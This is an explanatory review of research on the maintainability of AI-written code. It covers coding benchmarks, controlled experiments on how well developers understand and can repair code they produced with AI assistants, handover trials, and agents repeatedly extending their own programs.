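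Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on minor criteria, so more than 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches may have cleared every blocker. The score is therefore not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge.

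Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. In September, its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that its own model had scored 50.0% on the previous version of the benchmark, within a point of a much more expensive Anthropic model. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9%, which Cognition, to its credit, published. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of an open model, Kimi K3, whose score fell by almost the same amount, so the drop probably isn't a sign that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks in particular.

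Outsiders can't easily check any of these scores, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also lists scores, but takes them from Cognition. Lu and colleagues say the benchmark makes 81% fewer grading errors, but in one place they mean bad solutions that pass, compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another they mean errors of every kind, compared with several benchmarks. Snorkel AI has published half of its tasks, so others can test those, but it also has a commercial interest because AI developers pay it for data and evaluations.

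### Acceptance as a forecast

One FrontierCode task shows why a maintainer might reject code that works. The agent had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and send every warning in the program through it. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer had made this a blocker. Lu and colleagues explain that if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, to a file for example, only the first line of such a warning will go there.

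A reviewer's judgment is a prediction about maintainability by someone who knows the project well. The future change that the reviewer has in mind may never be needed, in which case the rejected patch would have done no harm. Reviewers also miss problems. The friend who checked the delivery program, for example, missed the second copy of the charging rules. Observing maintainability requires changing the code, and newer benchmarks do this by having agents extend the same program repeatedly.

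The human-written patches in METR's study could be used to check the forecasts. The maintainers asked for changes to about a third of them, although their projects had already merged them all. If the maintainers' objections were sound, the patches they objected to should have needed more repairs after merging than the ones they accepted. The projects' public histories would show whether they did.

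## Testing whether authors understand and can repair their own code

A reviewer can judge whether code looks maintainable, but the critic on Hacker News also wanted to know whether its author could maintain it. Several research groups have tested this by having people build something with or without AI, then questioning them about it, planting faults in it or asking them to change it.

### Cognitive debt

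The worry behind these experiments is cognitive debt, a term researchers use in two senses. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies it to teams. According to Martin Fowler's summary in *Fragments* (2026), a team accumulates cognitive debt when it loses its shared understanding of a system faster than it rebuilds it. (He is not the Fowler who proposed regenerating code.) *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) applies the term to a person who understands a system too poorly for a particular task. For example, the owner of the delivery program might know enough to change a price but too little to add a surcharge for islands.

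Developers have always had trouble understanding and repairing code they inherited or forgot. With AI, they can have the same trouble with code they just finished, because prompting lets them skip many of the choices and mistakes that would have taught them how it works. Storey (2026) warns that this loss of understanding tends not to show up as failing builds.

An author who prompts a tool still has to describe the task, read the output and fit it into the project. You would therefore expect them to understand the code better than a stranger would, but less well than if they had written it themselves. The experiments help to show where they fall between the two.

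### Finding planted faults

Oertel and colleagues recruited students, academic staff and professional developers, 35 of whom completed the experiment. Each participant received three small Java tasks, such as converting percentages into grades or calculating an invoice, that each needed only one method (a named block of code). They solved one task by hand, solved another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. Every solution had to pass the researchers' tests, and participants did not know they would see their code again.

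The experimenter then planted four faults in each participant's two programs, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The faulty code still compiled, but a condition might be reversed or a number off by one. Changing `charge + 5` to `charge - 5` in the delivery program would be such a fault. The participants searched for the faults without AI or any other help.

| | Self-written | AI-generated | Unseen |
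|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

Oertel and colleagues report that participants were 20% faster and found 11% more faults in self-written code. The 11% is a relative increase, from 80% to 88.5%. The absolute difference is 8.5 percentage points, or about one extra fault for every three programs.

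They tested statistical significance only for the last row, which combines speed and success and adjusts for participants' skill and differences between tasks. Participants needed 21.7% less time per fault in self-written code than in AI-generated code (95% interval about 1% to 38%). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Participants also needed 52.3% less time per fault in their AI-generated code than in a stranger's code they hadn't seen before (95% interval about 40% to 62%). So there is strong evidence that people learn something from code they produce by prompting, and weaker evidence that they learn less than they would by writing it.

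The advantage of self-written code came partly from memory. Participants said they recognised 59.3% of the faults they found in it because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% of those they found in AI-generated code. Remembering the code helps when a bug turns up the same afternoon, but probably helps less a year later.

The assistant also saved far more time than it added. Participants took 14 and a half minutes to build a program with it and nearly 25 minutes without it. After using it, they spent an extra 30 seconds searching for faults. That extra time would have to recur about 20 times to cancel out the ten minutes saved. However, this calculation leaves out the faults they missed, and the harm from a single wrong invoice can far outweigh a ten-minute saving. Oertel and colleagues describe the debt in their experiment as small and promptly repaid.

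*More Code, Less Understanding?*, a larger experiment by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, found a gap in the same direction. Each of 69 participants, including 14 professional developers, had up to 75 minutes for each of two tasks, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. A language model then wrote questions about each person's code, which they answered with the code in front of them. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. But the median participant had completed 84% of the task with AI and only 35% without, so the questions after the AI task were about much more finished programs, which are harder to know completely.

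### When an agent does the editing

Both of these experiments let participants decide how much of the work to hand over. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, controlled this more tightly by randomly assigning 54 computer science students to one of two tools based on GPT-4.1. The students used them to build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. One tool was a coding agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Every student had an AI tool, so the experiment compared two ways of using AI rather than AI use with none.

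Agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory. Agent users got roughly two-thirds right and chatbot users roughly 85%. The gap was widest when students saw two pieces of code that did the same thing and had to pick the one in their program. Agent users got 59% right, not much better than guessing, while chatbot users got 96%. Agent users also did worse at explaining what a piece of code was for (63% against 86%).

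However, the two groups scored almost the same, 74% and 75%, on questions about what would happen if the code changed. These questions are the closest to maintenance, so this result counts in the agent's favour. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved without knowing its code.

The agent also made it harder to tell from a finished game whether its author understood the code. Among chatbot users, students who scored higher on a preliminary web programming quiz also built better games. Among agent users, quiz scores didn't predict the quality of the game, but they still predicted how well students understood their code. A manager who sees only finished programs could therefore learn less about which authors can maintain them.

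### Extending the game without the agent

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their own games: a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot. Agent users understood their code less well, but their average score on this task was 3.8 percentage points higher. The 95% interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so there was no clear difference, but a large one can't be ruled out.

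Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. Their statistical model divides the 3.8 points into three parts:

- agent users gained 17.7 points because their first games were more complete;
- they lost 20.4 points because they understood their code less well;
- they gained 6.5 points for other reasons, an amount too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the first effect comes from the scoring. A game that couldn't place symbols or detect a win automatically failed six of the 12 rules. Both features belonged to the first task, so a student who hadn't finished them had to do so before earning those points.

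Comparing only students whose first games were equally good removes the 17.7 points and leaves agent users roughly 14 points behind, so the sign reverses after the adjustment.

This adjustment is debatable, because using the agent is what produced the better first games. Someone who chose the agent would get both the head start and the weaker understanding, so the unadjusted figure is the relevant one for choosing between the two tools.

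The adjustment also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Agent users generally built good games whatever their skill, while the chatbot users who did equally well tended to be strong programmers. Matching students by their first games therefore compares fairly typical agent users with unusually good chatbot users, who might have done better at the extension with either tool. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the preliminary quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure every difference in skill. The estimated loss of 20.4 points has a similar weakness, because students who understood their code better may also have been better programmers in other ways.

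There is still a reasonable case for the adjusted figure. The head start existed partly because the first task had a 50-minute limit. At work, a slower developer would usually keep going until the feature was finished, which would remove the head start but might leave the difference in understanding. A better test would give both groups as long as they needed, then start the extension once every game met all the requirements.

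### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) addresses the related question of whether people who use AI learn the tools they are working with. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to complete two tasks with or without a chat assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the developers had used before. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the averages as 50% and 67%.) The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

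The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Five participants in Oertel's experiment gave a similar explanation, saying their own mistakes had taught them where to look for faults.

Knowing a library is different from knowing your own program, so this trial doesn't measure how well authors can maintain their own code. But a maintainer who doesn't understand Trio will find it harder to repair any program that uses it.

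### Two smaller studies that found little difference

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests with Copilot, up from 4.2 without it. Their scores on questions about the codebase hardly changed, at 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone worked without Copilot first, and the familiarity they gained with the application could have hidden some loss of understanding, although they may also have been tired by the time they used Copilot.

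In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add user registration to a web application with more than 200 files. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could not. Both were then asked to add a login feature without any outside help. After the first task, average comprehension scores were 0.59 with AI and 0.62 without. With so few students, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 25 points worse with AI to 20 points better, so the true effect could be a loss as large as the one Balepur and colleagues found.

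Alakmeh and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences between people. They sorted the students into three types. Eight were "AI-steered" and had an average comprehension score of 0.36, while the other two types averaged 0.73 and 0.76. Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT finished the first task, but none of the eight finished the second.

The researchers sorted the students into types partly by their comprehension answers and task results, so these figures were bound to differ between types. Three of the AI-steered students did the first task without AI, so using AI during the experiment can't fully explain that type. It may partly describe students who were already struggling.

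### Habits that went with better understanding

The experiments agree fairly well on which users understood their code. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants who had AI and found six patterns of use. In three, people kept thinking about the code by asking only about concepts, asking for explanations along with the code, or generating code and then questioning the assistant about it. Each of these groups averaged at least 65% on the quiz. The groups that left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged less than 40%.

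These habits didn't always take much longer. The developers who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes on average and scored 65%, while those who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. But the first group had only seven people and the second only four.

Other studies found similar patterns:

- In Qiao's study, the students who understood more went back to look at code after writing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the rest.
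- In Balepur's, agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. Even the careful reviewers scored below the average chatbot user.
- In Oertel's, participants took longer to find faults if more of their final code came from the assistant, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts.

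Asking for explanations was associated with higher scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial, but the six students in Balepur's study who asked the agent to explain their project averaged only 64%. A question about a specific line may make people think more than a request to explain everything, or those six may already have been confused, but the numbers are too small to tell.

None of the researchers assigned these habits randomly, so good programmers may simply be more likely to have them. But some experimental evidence suggests that intentions matter. Oertel and colleagues cite work by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who used an external aid instead of their memory did worse on a surprise memory test. The harm almost vanished when they knew the test was coming. If the same is true of programming, an author who expects to explain the code later may learn more from the same tool.

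### How far these results apply

Most of the participants were students, and the code they wrote was tiny compared with a commercial system. Several of Oertel's participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task, which is plausible. The studies by Qiao and Alakmeh used larger codebases and found no clear gap, but the studies had few participants, who had not written most of the code themselves.

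The tools were also old. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, as did Alakmeh's group, while Oertel's group used Qwen3-32B, a small open model, with reasoning turned off. Current agents make fewer mistakes, so their users have fewer reasons to look closely. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than their chat assistant did, because using agents takes less thought. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model may write code closer to what its user expects, which would make the code easier to follow.

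Participants took all of these tests within hours of writing the code, but maintainers often return to code after months. People also forget code they wrote by hand, so the advantage of writing it that way could shrink over time. It could also grow, if each change that an author only half understands makes the next one harder to follow. Only a much longer study could show which happens.

The planted faults were also easier to describe than many real ones. Searching one method for a changed symbol doesn't test whether an author knows, for example, that the delivery program's refund form has its own copy of the charging rules.

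The most important limit is that participants had to repair or extend their code without their usual AI. Most maintainers can ask an agent to find the fault, and a good agent might do it faster than any of these participants. The experiments therefore can't show that AI-assisted software will go unrepaired. They are more informative about what happens when the agent fails, or when someone has to decide whether its repair is right. Six of Oertel's participants described repeatedly pasting in an error message, receiving new code and getting another error, and once someone is stuck in that loop, the repair depends on what they know.

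### How a team can test itself

A team can run a version of these tests in an afternoon, using its own code and the people who will maintain it.

1. Choose about six recent changes of similar size by different authors, and note how much of each an agent wrote. If nobody writes code by hand any more, give each author a colleague's change as well. Oertel's participants did much better on code they had prompted than on unseen code, so an author who does no better on their own change has probably learned little from making it.
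2. Have a language model write questions about each change, as Martin-Lopez and colleagues did. Some should ask where the code does something, and others why it works that way or what would happen if a line changed. A colleague should remove any that a keyword search could answer. The author gets 20 minutes, with the code open but no AI.
3. Have a colleague plant a few faults in a separate copy, including one that involves two files. Run the automated tests first, since faults that they catch are less of a concern. Then give the author a symptom, such as "customers on islands get too little money back", and time how long they take to find the cause.
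4. Ask for two small changes, one without AI and one with the team's normal tools. If the author fails only without AI, the team depends on the agent for that code, which may be acceptable if the agent is reliable and always available.
5. Put some of the same questions to whoever would cover for the author. The published experiments tested individuals, while Storey's concern is what the team as a whole understands.

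The check can find particular pieces of code that nobody can explain, but it won't show whether AI harms understanding in general. With six authors and four faults each, the difference between Oertel's 88.5% and 80% would be only two faults out of 24. It is worth announcing the check in advance, which may encourage authors to pay attention as they work, and keeping the scores out of performance reviews, so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

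When an author does badly, the team can have them trace the code with a colleague, simplify the parts they can't explain and repeat the test with a different fault. This is easiest soon after the change, while the author still remembers what they asked the agent to do. For a small component that would be easy to replace, it may be reasonable to accept that the author doesn't fully understand it.

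## Testing whether another developer can extend the code

A developer who understands a program perfectly may still leave the company, and then someone else has to change it. A handover test measures how well that goes. One developer writes a feature, a second developer who has never seen it builds on it, and researchers time the second developer and inspect the result. *Echoes of AI*, by Borg and colleagues, reports a test of this kind.

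### A recipe website changes hands

The developers worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,000 lines that consultants wrote for the experiment, deliberately making the code mediocre and the tests incomplete. In phase 1, developers added a filter for the total time a recipe takes and fixed a planted bug. In phase 2, new developers each took over one of those versions and added a filter for cost per serving, without AI. Both filters required changes to the same search method, so the second developer had to work with the first one's code.

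In *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2024) counted a solution only if it passed the acceptance tests. Of the 151 participants whose solutions passed, 95% were professional developers. Phase 1 produced 39 versions written with AI and 37 without. In phase 2, 40 developers extended an AI-assisted version and 35 extended one written without AI. The researchers had published their plan before collecting any data, which made it harder to pick a favourable measure afterwards.

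### What was random and what was not

In phase 1, developers worked the way they preferred. The researchers put 118 volunteers who habitually used AI and liked it into the AI group, and drew the comparison group from everyone else. They did this partly because people who are told to give up their usual tools may use them anyway. But the groups then differed in more than AI use. For example, the AI group had more Java beginners. Because the comparison is observational, the 30.7% reduction in median time could be partly due to the people rather than the tools.

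Phase 2 was a randomised trial in that new developers were randomly assigned code to extend, but the original developers had not been randomly assigned to use AI. The AI-assisted versions came from people who liked AI, and the other versions came from people who mostly didn't. Phase 2 therefore compares the two sets of code fairly, but the sets differ in who wrote them as well as in whether AI was used. In a second, Bayesian analysis, Borg and colleagues adjusted for the original developers' self-rated Java skill, but this can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

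Dropouts could also have biased the results, since only 75 of the 225 people assigned to phase 2 submitted a working solution. If AI-assisted code had driven more people to give up, the trial would have missed that code's worst effects. This probably didn't happen on a large scale. Each version went to about three developers, so roughly a third of the developers in each group finished.

### The results of the second phase

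| Outcome | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth afterwards | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage afterwards | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |

CodeHealth is an automated quality score from 1 to 10, and test coverage is the share of the program's lines that its tests run. None of the differences was statistically significant. If the two kinds of code were equally easy to extend, a gap in times at least this large would still occur by chance 56% of the time (p = 0.56).

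The Bayesian analysis starts from an assumption about the likely effect, called a prior, and updates it with the data. It produces a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect if the model and the prior are right. Borg and colleagues report these estimates for code written by habitual AI users, where they expected the effect of AI to be largest. Developers extended that code an estimated 12.6% faster, with an interval from 46% faster to 33% slower. The probability that they were faster at all was 76%, but it fell below 40% with a pessimistic prior, so the data don't settle whether they were faster.

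The result for CodeHealth was firmer. Code from habitual AI users ended up 0.10 points higher (interval 0.02 to 0.19), whichever prior the researchers used. The code author's skill in Java had a larger effect, with a difference of 0.16 points between beginners and advanced developers. The model predicted a gain of about one percentage point in test coverage, but the true gain could easily be zero.

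The paper's wording became more cautious between versions, although the main comparisons stayed the same. The first version's abstract first reported that AI use "led to a modest speedup in subsequent evolution" and slightly higher CodeHealth, before adding that neither difference was significant overall. In the third version, which matches the article Borg and colleagues published in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2026, the abstract reports no significant differences and describes any improvements as "at most small and highly uncertain". Anyone who cites the study as evidence that AI makes code easier to maintain is relying on the earlier wording.

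### How CodeHealth works, and who sells it

CodeHealth starts each file at 10 and subtracts points for code smells, which are patterns that tend to make code harder to understand. It checks for more than 25 kinds, then averages the file scores into a project score, giving longer files more weight. One smell, called a bumpy road, is a function with several separate blocks of nested conditions. RecipeFinder's search method had this smell, and 72% of the AI group removed it in phase 1, compared with 46% of the other group.

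The researchers made two of the rules stricter for this experiment, because the normal settings suit large commercial systems. For instance, the tool marked a method as too complex at a cyclomatic complexity of 4 instead of 9.

Even so, the scores could not differ much. RecipeFinder began at 8.3 with 47 files, and the median developer in phase 2 changed four. A 100-line file makes up about 5% of a 2,000-line program, so if its score drops by two points, the project's average drops by only 0.1. A difference of a few hundredths in the average can therefore reflect a noticeable change in the code that people worked on.

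Opposite changes can also cancel out in the average. Developers who received AI-assisted code were more likely to write long compound conditions (18% against 3%), usually by adding a check for cost to existing checks for the search text and the time. Those who received the other code more often passed around loose numbers and strings (26% against 8%). CodeHealth penalises both. With so many code smells compared, some differences this large could be due to chance.

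Third, CodeHealth doesn't measure how much code there is. One developer in phase 1 used AI as heavily as possible and added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, yet that version had the second-highest score of the phase. The highest score, 9.12, went to another heavy AI user, who added 3,094 lines. The largest addition without AI was 660 lines. More code is usually more work to read and maintain, however tidy each file is, and Borg and colleagues list this bloat among their main concerns. Nobody finished extending the top-scoring version, but that isn't evidence against it, because with three receivers per version and a one-in-three chance that each would finish, about 30% of versions would go unextended.

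Borg works for CodeScene, the company that sells the CodeHealth tool, and he co-wrote much of the research that supports the score. Three of his co-authors work for Equal Experts, a consultancy that offers AI-assisted development. The paper discloses all this, and the data are public. Completion time, the trial's main measure, doesn't depend on CodeHealth, so a reader who distrusts the score can still use it.

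### How much harm the trial rules out

The upper end of the interval for completion time is 38 extra minutes, which is 22% of the 173 minutes that receivers needed for code written without AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted code didn't take 50% longer to extend. It can't rule out a 20% increase, which was enough to cancel the whole saving from writing the first version of Quigley's billing feature with AI. The interval also includes the possibility that AI-assisted code takes about half as long to extend.

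These limits are approximate. About half the participants took breaks, and many of them later estimated their working time to the nearest half hour. Some receivers also worked on the same version, so the 75 results came from only 51 versions. The analysis treated all 75 as independent, which probably makes the intervals slightly too narrow.

Participants spent much of the measured time on work unrelated to the inherited code. Many struggled to set up Java or hadn't used it for years. One receiver recorded an hour and a half but thought the code changes themselves had taken less than five minutes. If 100 of the 173 minutes typically went on such preparation, an extra 38 minutes would be an increase of about half in the remaining 73. The trial is therefore compatible with an effect on the programming itself that is larger than 22%.

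The intervals exclude average losses of more than 0.03 points in CodeHealth and one percentage point in coverage. But the researchers measured both after the second developer had finished, and some of these developers cleaned up the code they inherited. One spent seven hours on an AI-assisted version and raised its CodeHealth by 0.60. In a case like that, poor code would take the second developer more time, but the final score would not show it.

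This evidence comes from one small feature in a small program, handed over to another developer once. It would not have shown damage that builds up over many changes or in the structure of a large system.

### Ratings from reviewers in GitHub's trial

GitHub reached a more favourable conclusion in *Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?*, a 2024 blog post about its own trial. It randomly assigned experienced Python developers to work with or without Copilot on a web server for restaurant reviews. The trial produced 202 valid submissions, 104 with Copilot and 98 without. Twenty-five developers whose own code had passed all ten of the trial's tests then reviewed the submissions without knowing which were written with Copilot.

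This design fixes the main weakness of Borg's by randomly choosing which authors used AI. Its own weakness is that reviewers only predicted how maintainable the code would be, and nobody had to change it.

They rated code written with Copilot 2.47% more maintainable and 3.62% more readable, and were 5% more likely to approve it. They also found slightly fewer faults in it, such as unclear names and repeated code. Submissions averaged 4.63 faults with Copilot and 5.35 without, a difference of less than one fault in a program of about 85 lines.

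Of the four ratings, maintainability also has the least secure result. Its p-value was 0.041, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Testing four ratings makes a chance difference more likely, and a common correction for this lowers the limit to 0.0125. Only the p-values for readability, reliability and conciseness are below that limit.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. GitHub writes that at least ten people reviewed each submission, which would require at least 2,020 reviews, but it counts 1,293. The post gives the gains in the four ratings as 1–3%, but its table shows gains of 2.47% to 4.16%. GitHub also corrected its data after publication. It first reported that Copilot users were 56% more likely to pass all the tests, according to Neowin's *GitHub's claims under scrutiny over Copilot's questionable code quality metrics*, and now reports 53.2%.

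Dan Cîmpianu, a Romanian developer, published a critique soon after the trial came out. Computing's *Does GitHub's Copilot AI really "improve code quality"?* reports his arguments that the task was too simple, that Copilot's training data probably already covered it well, and that the reviews weren't rigorous enough. The point about training data matters most here, because a model trained on thousands of similar web servers may write a tidy one and still do badly on a company's unusual billing rules.

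GitHub sells Copilot, designed the trial and announced the result in a post that invites readers to start using the product. A randomised trial with blind reviewers shouldn't be dismissed for that, but the inconsistent figures make outside checking more important than usual. Taken at face value, the trial is weak evidence that Copilot slightly improved how other programmers rated a small, familiar program. Borg's null result is compatible with an improvement that small.

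### Handovers of code written by agents

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated Borg's experiment with coding agents writing the code and people extending it. His participants worked between October 2024 and January 2025, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none of them gave an agent the whole task. The best evidence on handing code to another human developer therefore concerns tools from late 2024.

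Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested handovers in which an agent also receives the code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, they removed the contents of selected functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to resolve a real issue, starting from either the rewritten functions or the human originals.

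Agents resolved fewer issues on agent-written code than on the human originals in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models and four benchmarks. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. The human originals were public, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have given the originals an advantage. Cyclomatic complexity and similar measures generally didn't explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained it better. CodeHealth mostly counts structural patterns, so it could give the same score to two versions that differ in these ways.

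*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents did worse on code that agents had changed, by 5.6 points on average. But the disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code still passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved. The two studies disagree about whether working agent code is harder for an agent to build on, and neither shows how well a person could build on it. Patel and colleagues didn't test human developers because they would have had to recruit a large number of them.

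### Running a handover test

A company can run a small handover test on its own code, and Borg's experience suggests how to avoid much of the noise. The receivers should be people who would take over the code and haven't seen it before. Each receiver should extend two features, one that an agent mostly wrote and one that a person wrote, in random order. This compares each receiver with themselves, so large differences in speed between developers matter less. If the team has no recent handwritten code, it can compare AI-written code that the author reviewed closely with code that the author barely read.

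The developers who took over code in Borg's study worked without AI, but most maintainers now have it, so the main test should allow the team's normal tools. A second round without them is useful, as in the test for authors. If the expected maintainer is an agent, the test should start it in a new session and record what the run costs as well as whether it succeeds. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found that cleaner code did not affect whether agents finished their tasks, but it did reduce their footprint.

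The tasks should come from the team's list of planned work and require changes to the inherited code. One repair and one extension, each taking a few hours, would be reasonable. Some of Borg's receivers needed fewer than ten new lines, which is too little to reveal much about the inherited code. The code should pass all its existing tests before the handover, or the receiver's time will include repairs unrelated to readability. Someone other than the receiver should write hidden tests for the new behaviour and for nearby features that the change might break.

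Developers extending the code need to know when to stop. Borg and colleagues deliberately left the standard of quality vague, and one developer spent another eight to twelve hours tidying code that already passed the tests. A simple rule is to end the task when a named reviewer would merge the change.

Set up the receiver's computer in advance and start the clock only when the program runs on it. Then record separately:

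- the time until the receiver finds the right place to make the change;
- the time until the new feature works;
- the time until the reviewer accepts it;
- anything that broke, including faults the receiver didn't notice.

The test needs a time limit, and anyone who reaches it or gives up should count as unfinished rather than be left out of the results. The code's author shouldn't help during the test, but recording every question the receiver wanted to ask is useful, because the answers belong in the documentation.

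The delivery program shows why the list includes breakages. Suppose its owner had asked the freelancer in the first week to add a surcharge for one region. He might have updated the checkout and the invoice within an hour, and a test that only timed him would have counted the handover as a success. A hidden test that processed a return from that region would have failed, leading the owner to the second copy of the charging rules months before any customer lost money.

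## Testing whether coding agents can keep extending their own work

A handover test covers one change by a new person, but an agent that maintains a project may make hundreds of changes, each building on its own earlier ones. Single-change benchmarks such as SWE-bench can't measure how well agents do this, because each task starts from code that people designed. In an online shop, for example, those people may have kept the delivery charges in one clearly named function, so the agent only has to find it. An agent that wrote the whole shop itself might have scattered the charges over three files, which would cause no trouble until the courier changed its prices. To find such problems, a benchmark has to make agents extend code they wrote themselves.

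A benchmark can have large tasks without testing whether agents can extend their own code. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), each task combines the changes between two releases of a real project, but the agent always starts from human-written code and never has to return to code it wrote itself.

### A program built in stages

SlopCodeBench, named after the slang for careless AI output, makes agents extend their own code. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, according to Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. At each checkpoint after the first, the agent receives a new specification and extends the program it built at the previous one. Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison leads the project, and Snorkel AI is among its funders.

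The specifications cover only what a user of the program would see, such as its commands and output. The agent chooses the files, the functions and the overall design. It sees a few examples but none of the tests. It begins each checkpoint in a new session, with no record of its earlier work except the code.

One of the problems is a code-search tool with five checkpoints. The first requires a program that searches Python files for a phrase or text pattern and prints the position of every match. The second adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns that depend on the structure of the code, such as `$X == $X`, which should match any expression compared with itself, however long it is. Later checkpoints add more languages and automatic replacement of matches, with rules for conflicting replacements.

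An agent can pass the first checkpoint with a loop that reads each file and a branch for each kind of rule. The third checkpoint requires a parser, because a plain text search can't reliably tell where an expression ends. If the agent kept reading, matching and printing separate, it can add a new matcher, but if it put everything in a single function, it has to restructure that function or add more branches. One run ended with a 117-line function that contained nearly all of the program's decision logic.

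### How the benchmark measures erosion and verbosity

Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. The calculation first gives each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the total mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and five with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, or 80 in all. Erosion is 200/280, or about 71%.

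Because of the threshold, a small edit can sharply change a single program's score. If the agent splits the large function's 19 decisions between two 50-line functions, their complexities are 10 and 11, and erosion falls to 34%. If it then removes one redundant decision from the more complex function, both have a complexity of 10 and erosion falls to zero, although a maintainer would hardly notice the difference.

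Verbosity is the share of lines that match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate the structure of other code. If 30 lines of a 100-line program match the list and 20 are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, verbosity is 40%. One of the list's 205 distinct rules flags `10 < weight and weight < 20`, because Python allows the shorter `10 < weight < 20`. Few maintainers would struggle with the longer version, so the score partly reflects taste. The project's launch post, *slop code bench*, says that the word "slop" refers to surface patterns "without implying a judgment of overall code quality".

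### What happened to the code

Orlanski's team tested 15 agents, and none completed any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints under the strict rule, which counts a checkpoint only if the agent also solved every earlier one. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase comes from the code growing, but erosion is a proportion, so growth alone wouldn't raise it.

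Claude Opus 4.7's work on a resource manager shows how this can happen. Over eight checkpoints, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function first used Python's standard tool for reading command options, but by the end it read seven options by hand, each through two nearly identical branches. Opus never moved the common steps into a shared function. Duplicated code also explains most of the rise in verbosity across all runs. Its share nearly doubled, while the density of other wasteful patterns hardly changed.

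For comparison, the team measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories at up to 30 points in their histories:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The levels differ a lot, but verbosity rose almost as often in the human projects. The team reports that it rose about seven times as fast per step in the agents' code, but an agent's run had five or six checkpoints on average, while the team sampled about 29 commits (saved changes) per human project. Over a whole run or history, the typical rise comes to roughly 0.06 in both cases, though the agents took far less time. A rise of 0.06 explains little of the gap between 0.44 and 0.19, so most of that gap must have been there from the first checkpoint.

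A project can have high erosion and still be maintainable. The most popular repositories, those with at least 10,000 GitHub stars, had an average erosion of 0.37, slightly higher than the 0.33 for hobby projects. Scikit-learn scored 0.41, and people have maintained it for many years.

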